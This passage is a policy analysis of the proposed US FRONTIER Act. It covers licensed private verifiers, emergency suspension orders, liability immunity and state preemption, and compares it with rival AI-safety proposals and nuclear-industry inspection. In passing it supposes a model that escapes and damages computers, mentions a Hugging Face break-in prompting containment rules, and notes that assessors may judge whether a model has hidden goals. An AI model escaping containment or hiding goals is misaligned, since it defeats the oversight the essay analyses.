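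To register, a large developer only has to supply its names, addresses, main owners and contacts and pay the fee. The bill gives the under secretary no grounds for refusing, although the requirement is worded like a license, since the developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is less than this developer takes in over two hours.

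Six months after the release, the IVO reports that the model could help criminals attack power grids, and it recommends the $300 million precaution from the earlier example. The developer has fourteen days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The developer must send the main findings and the opinion to the under secretary within thirty days of the report.

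The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for hiding records from the IVO or missing these deadlines. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the system, would have to sue to collect the fine. The bill does not list rejecting the IVO's advice as a punishable violation. But a developer that had promised the precaution in its own framework could be fined for breaking that promise, which gives developers a reason to promise as little as the under secretary's rules allow.

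The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this "a visibility bill at heart," but one with "a big stick attached." The second phrase refers to the emergency order. If the IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then immediately suspend the model with a provisional order, but has no deadline for deciding and can choose to do nothing.

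A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the secretary must then decide within thirty days whether "adequate evidence" supports the order. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer can't go to court until there is a final order, except to raise constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

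This would be a big improvement on the letter that took Mythos and Fable offline in June 2026. The secretary would have to explain the decision, send it to Congress within three days and publish any final order. The order could restrict particular users or uses instead of the whole model, or stop a developer from training a model or using it internally.

An order could come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but strangers who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

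The secretary's power may also be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster isn't close. A judge might well give more weight to the word "imminent."

The bill would also reduce the government's power by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still use export controls as it did in June, but only if that risk was not a substantial part of its reasons.

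Finally, an order would end after 135 days without a new finding, and the developer could then put the model back on sale without anyone deciding that it was safe. By contrast, when the NRC closed Peach Bottom in 1987, the reactors stayed closed until the owner persuaded the agency to let them restart.

### What happens to lawsuits

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no immunity from lawsuits and says the bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone. This is accurate for developers, but the summary leaves out the bill's liability shield for IVOs.

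Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for the losses if a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed became a real disaster. The only exception would be for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly approved worthless safeguards and the model then escaped and did $2 billion of damage to other companies' computers, those companies could sue the developer but not the IVO, because nobody was physically hurt.

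The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects the makers of drugs and vaccines for public health emergencies, including the Covid vaccines, from liability. An earlier draft of the bill still contained the phrase "covered countermeasure," the PREP Act's term for such products. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the PREP Act also provides for a federal fund to compensate people with serious injuries.

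IVOs have a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A firm with a few dozen employees could never pay for a $100 billion disaster, and few firms would accept the work if one missed flaw could ruin them. Congress could solve this by capping an IVO's liability, for example at ten times its yearly fees. Unlike the bill's near-total immunity, a cap would still leave the IVO with something to lose.

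The effect on claims against developers is less certain. The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. That would override large parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce laws that don't target AI developers, so Bonta's suit against OpenAI, which relies on general business and nuisance laws, would probably survive.

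Negligence law is also general, so victims could probably still sue developers for carelessness. But the ban covers any state "requirement," and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a similar word in the law on medical devices included duties created by state tort law. A developer might argue that a jury can't hold it negligent for failing to hire an outside tester, since the bill covers outside testing. The exception for general laws is a good answer to that argument. Congress could remove the doubt by restoring the earlier draft's sentence preserving common-law claims.

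If these lawsuits survive, much of the enforcement would come through them. An IVO report recommending a precaution that the developer rejected would be powerful evidence of negligence after an accident, and the bill requires both the IVO and the developer to keep the report for at least five years. A developer with $60 billion might buy the $300 million precaution for that reason alone. If Congress later gave developers a liability shield, they would have much less reason to follow an IVO's advice.

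### The earlier draft

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from this draft.

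The new version is stronger in an emergency. The draft required an IVO to report an imminent catastrophic risk only if the developer had also broken the law, and gave it seven days to do so. The report went to the attorney general, who could seek fines and a court order. The draft did not provide for emergency orders. It also gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act.

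But the draft was stronger on routine supervision. It gave CAISI the job of licensing IVOs, authorized $100 million a year for three years, and let the center charge IVOs and large developers for the full cost of the system. Any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO. The draft also had a section protecting employees who report violations, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

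The draft would have blocked every state law specifically regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban on state laws has no expiry date. Price-Anderson's early renewals gave Congress a chance to win better terms for the public, and an expiry date on this ban could do the same.

### Rival proposals

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Politico published the text on October 16. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic admitted that a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised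 to rewrite it.

The advantage of going to court first is that a president can't fire a judge for refusing to block a rival's model or for insisting on blocking a friend's. It need not be slow, since judges can issue temporary orders within days. But a judge has no technical staff, and the government would have little evidence to present if unlicensed evaluators had missed the danger.

Dario Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The power to block training is close to the AEC's construction permit, because officials could act before the dangerous product existed. The resident evaluators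 resemble the NRC's inspectors. David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic can withstand delays that might ruin a smaller company, but the waiting period would also slow Anthropic.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring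 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A duty of care could help or hurt victims, depending on who can enforce it. If victims can use a breach of the duty as evidence in a negligence case, the bill would make it easier to sue. If only the commerce secretary can enforce the duty and the bill overrides state tort law, the bill would be a liability shield. The distinction matters for the senators' draft because it would also override state AI laws.

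The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. They were close to an agreement when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a summary of a Punchbowl report by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to block models.

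A proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would come closest to licensing. Under the framework described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* similarly recommends a government license for every frontier model, based on audits by approved organizations.

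Cantwell's plan depends heavily on NIST. If NIST's standards were late, developers could not release covered models, and NIST would face intense political pressure to publish something quickly. If the standards were vague, different auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Even so, a developer would have to satisfy someone else before selling its model, which the FRONTIER Act does not require.

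| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO the developer hires | Commerce secretary, with court review later | Introduced in the House, not law |
| Great American AI Act | An IVO the developer hires | A court, at the attorney general's request | Draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its main AI safety provisions |
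| Anthropic's draft | Unlicensed evaluators | A court | Unofficial draft under revision |
| Amodei's proposals | Outside testers and resident evaluators | The government, including during training | An essay |
| Senate talks | In dispute | The government, with a challenge in court | No text published when the terms emerged in September |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | An auditor, by withholding approval | An outline |

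None of these bills had become law by early December. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add language on containing models during tests, following the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quotes sources who considered the Senate bill the only one with a chance before 2027.

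Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), so Cantwell will probably have more influence over the next version.

### The case for private inspectors

The FRONTIER Act relies on an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what result it wants, license private regulators to achieve it, and require companies to buy their services. Fathom, the nonprofit where Dean Ball developed his own version of the idea, has promoted IVOs to state and federal lawmakers. Like Ball, it argues that private experts would keep up with AI better than an agency. It also argues that the public would trust these experts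 more than companies that check themselves.

The strongest part of this case is hiring, because an IVO could pay an engineer $500,000 a year without asking Congress to change the federal pay scale. It also would not shut down when Congress failed to pass a budget, and a president could not dismiss its director.

But the developer would choose and pay its IVO. Suppose an IVO has two clients, each paying $20 million a year, and expects to keep both for five years. It finds a serious problem at one and thinks that reporting it would create a 30% chance of losing that client, an expected cost of $30 million. Losing its license would mean losing both clients, which would cost it $200 million. The IVO therefore has a financial reason to be honest only if it sees at least a 15% chance that the under secretary will catch it being lenient and revoke the license. Because of the immunity clause, it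 would not also risk having to pay damages.

This calculation leaves out professional pride, which is probably strong among people who choose this work. It also leaves out conflict-of-interest rules, which could help. The bill forbids financial ties between a large developer and its yearly compliance auditor, and it bars the developer from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. For IVOs, whose judgments matter more, the bill leaves most of the details to the under secretary's rules.

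An experiment in India suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor makes a large difference to how honestly the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

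Congress could easily copy the first two changes by charging developers a fee and letting the under secretary assign the IVOs. The third is harder to copy because, while a second auditor can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, two skilled teams could disagree about whether a model has hidden goals.

### Are there enough assessors, and who checks them?

Few organizations can assess a frontier model today. METR, one of the best known, called its review of Anthropic's August risk report "relatively lightweight." An IVO would have to do much more, examining the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards at least twice a year and judging them against an acceptable level of risk. It could subcontract some of the work, but its subcontractors would have to come from the same small group of experts.

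The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, observes that a system of private assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Five clients are also too few for much competition among IVOs. If three IVOs shared them, at least one would have a single client and would close if that client left.

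The under secretary would have some ways to check the IVOs. IVOs would have to submit their methods for approval, and panels of experts could advise on licenses. The under secretary could see the unredacted reports and order another assessment at any time, including to verify the first one's findings. GAO would report every year on how many IVOs existed and how independent they were.

The bill also requires the under secretary to revoke an IVO's license if, for example, the IVO loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the IVO can keep its license if it had identified the weakness and recommended a good enough fix. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, but they may list so many that the serious ones are hard to find.

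All of this requires government staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one, and the bill provides no money for them. It also doesn't give them the right to test the model themselves. They would see the IVO's report and supporting materials, much as officials in 1955 saw Cutter's records for the batches it wanted to sell.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes government examiners instead, along with binding federal standards for each developer's framework. This is closer to bank supervision, where federal examiners work inside the largest banks. The government would need more experts than under the FRONTIER Act, but it would see the evidence directly.

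### What nuclear power's private inspectors can teach

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that private inspection can work. The industry founded it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who dislike having the lowest-rated plant among their peers.

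Nuclear power companies have an unusual reason to care about each other's safety. A serious accident at one plant could close the others, and under Price-Anderson all the owners would help pay for it. They also compete very little, so a company can let another's engineers inspect its plant without risking its customers. AI developers also fear that one disaster would bring strict rules for all of them, but they are rivals with valuable secrets.

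Every American nuclear power company belongs to INPO and pays dues, and an owner that gets a bad grade can't hire a more lenient institute. INPO's success is therefore evidence for a single industry-wide inspector rather than for the proposed system of IVOs, in which each company would choose its own.

INPO has also relied on the government. The executives who lost their jobs after ignoring INPO's warnings ran Philadelphia Electric, which owned Peach Bottom. INPO had criticized that plant for years without getting its problems fixed. It sent its harshest letter in January 1988. By then the NRC had already closed the plant, and the company needed the NRC's approval to reopen it.

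Even two sets of inspectors can miss something. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water inside. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage. The NRC's staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run until February.

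Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own, insures against damage to the plants themselves. It considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade can cost a plant's owner money before any accident happens. An insurer that overlooks a defect may have to pay for the resulting accident, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an IVO that overlooked one would keep its fee and the victims could not sue it.
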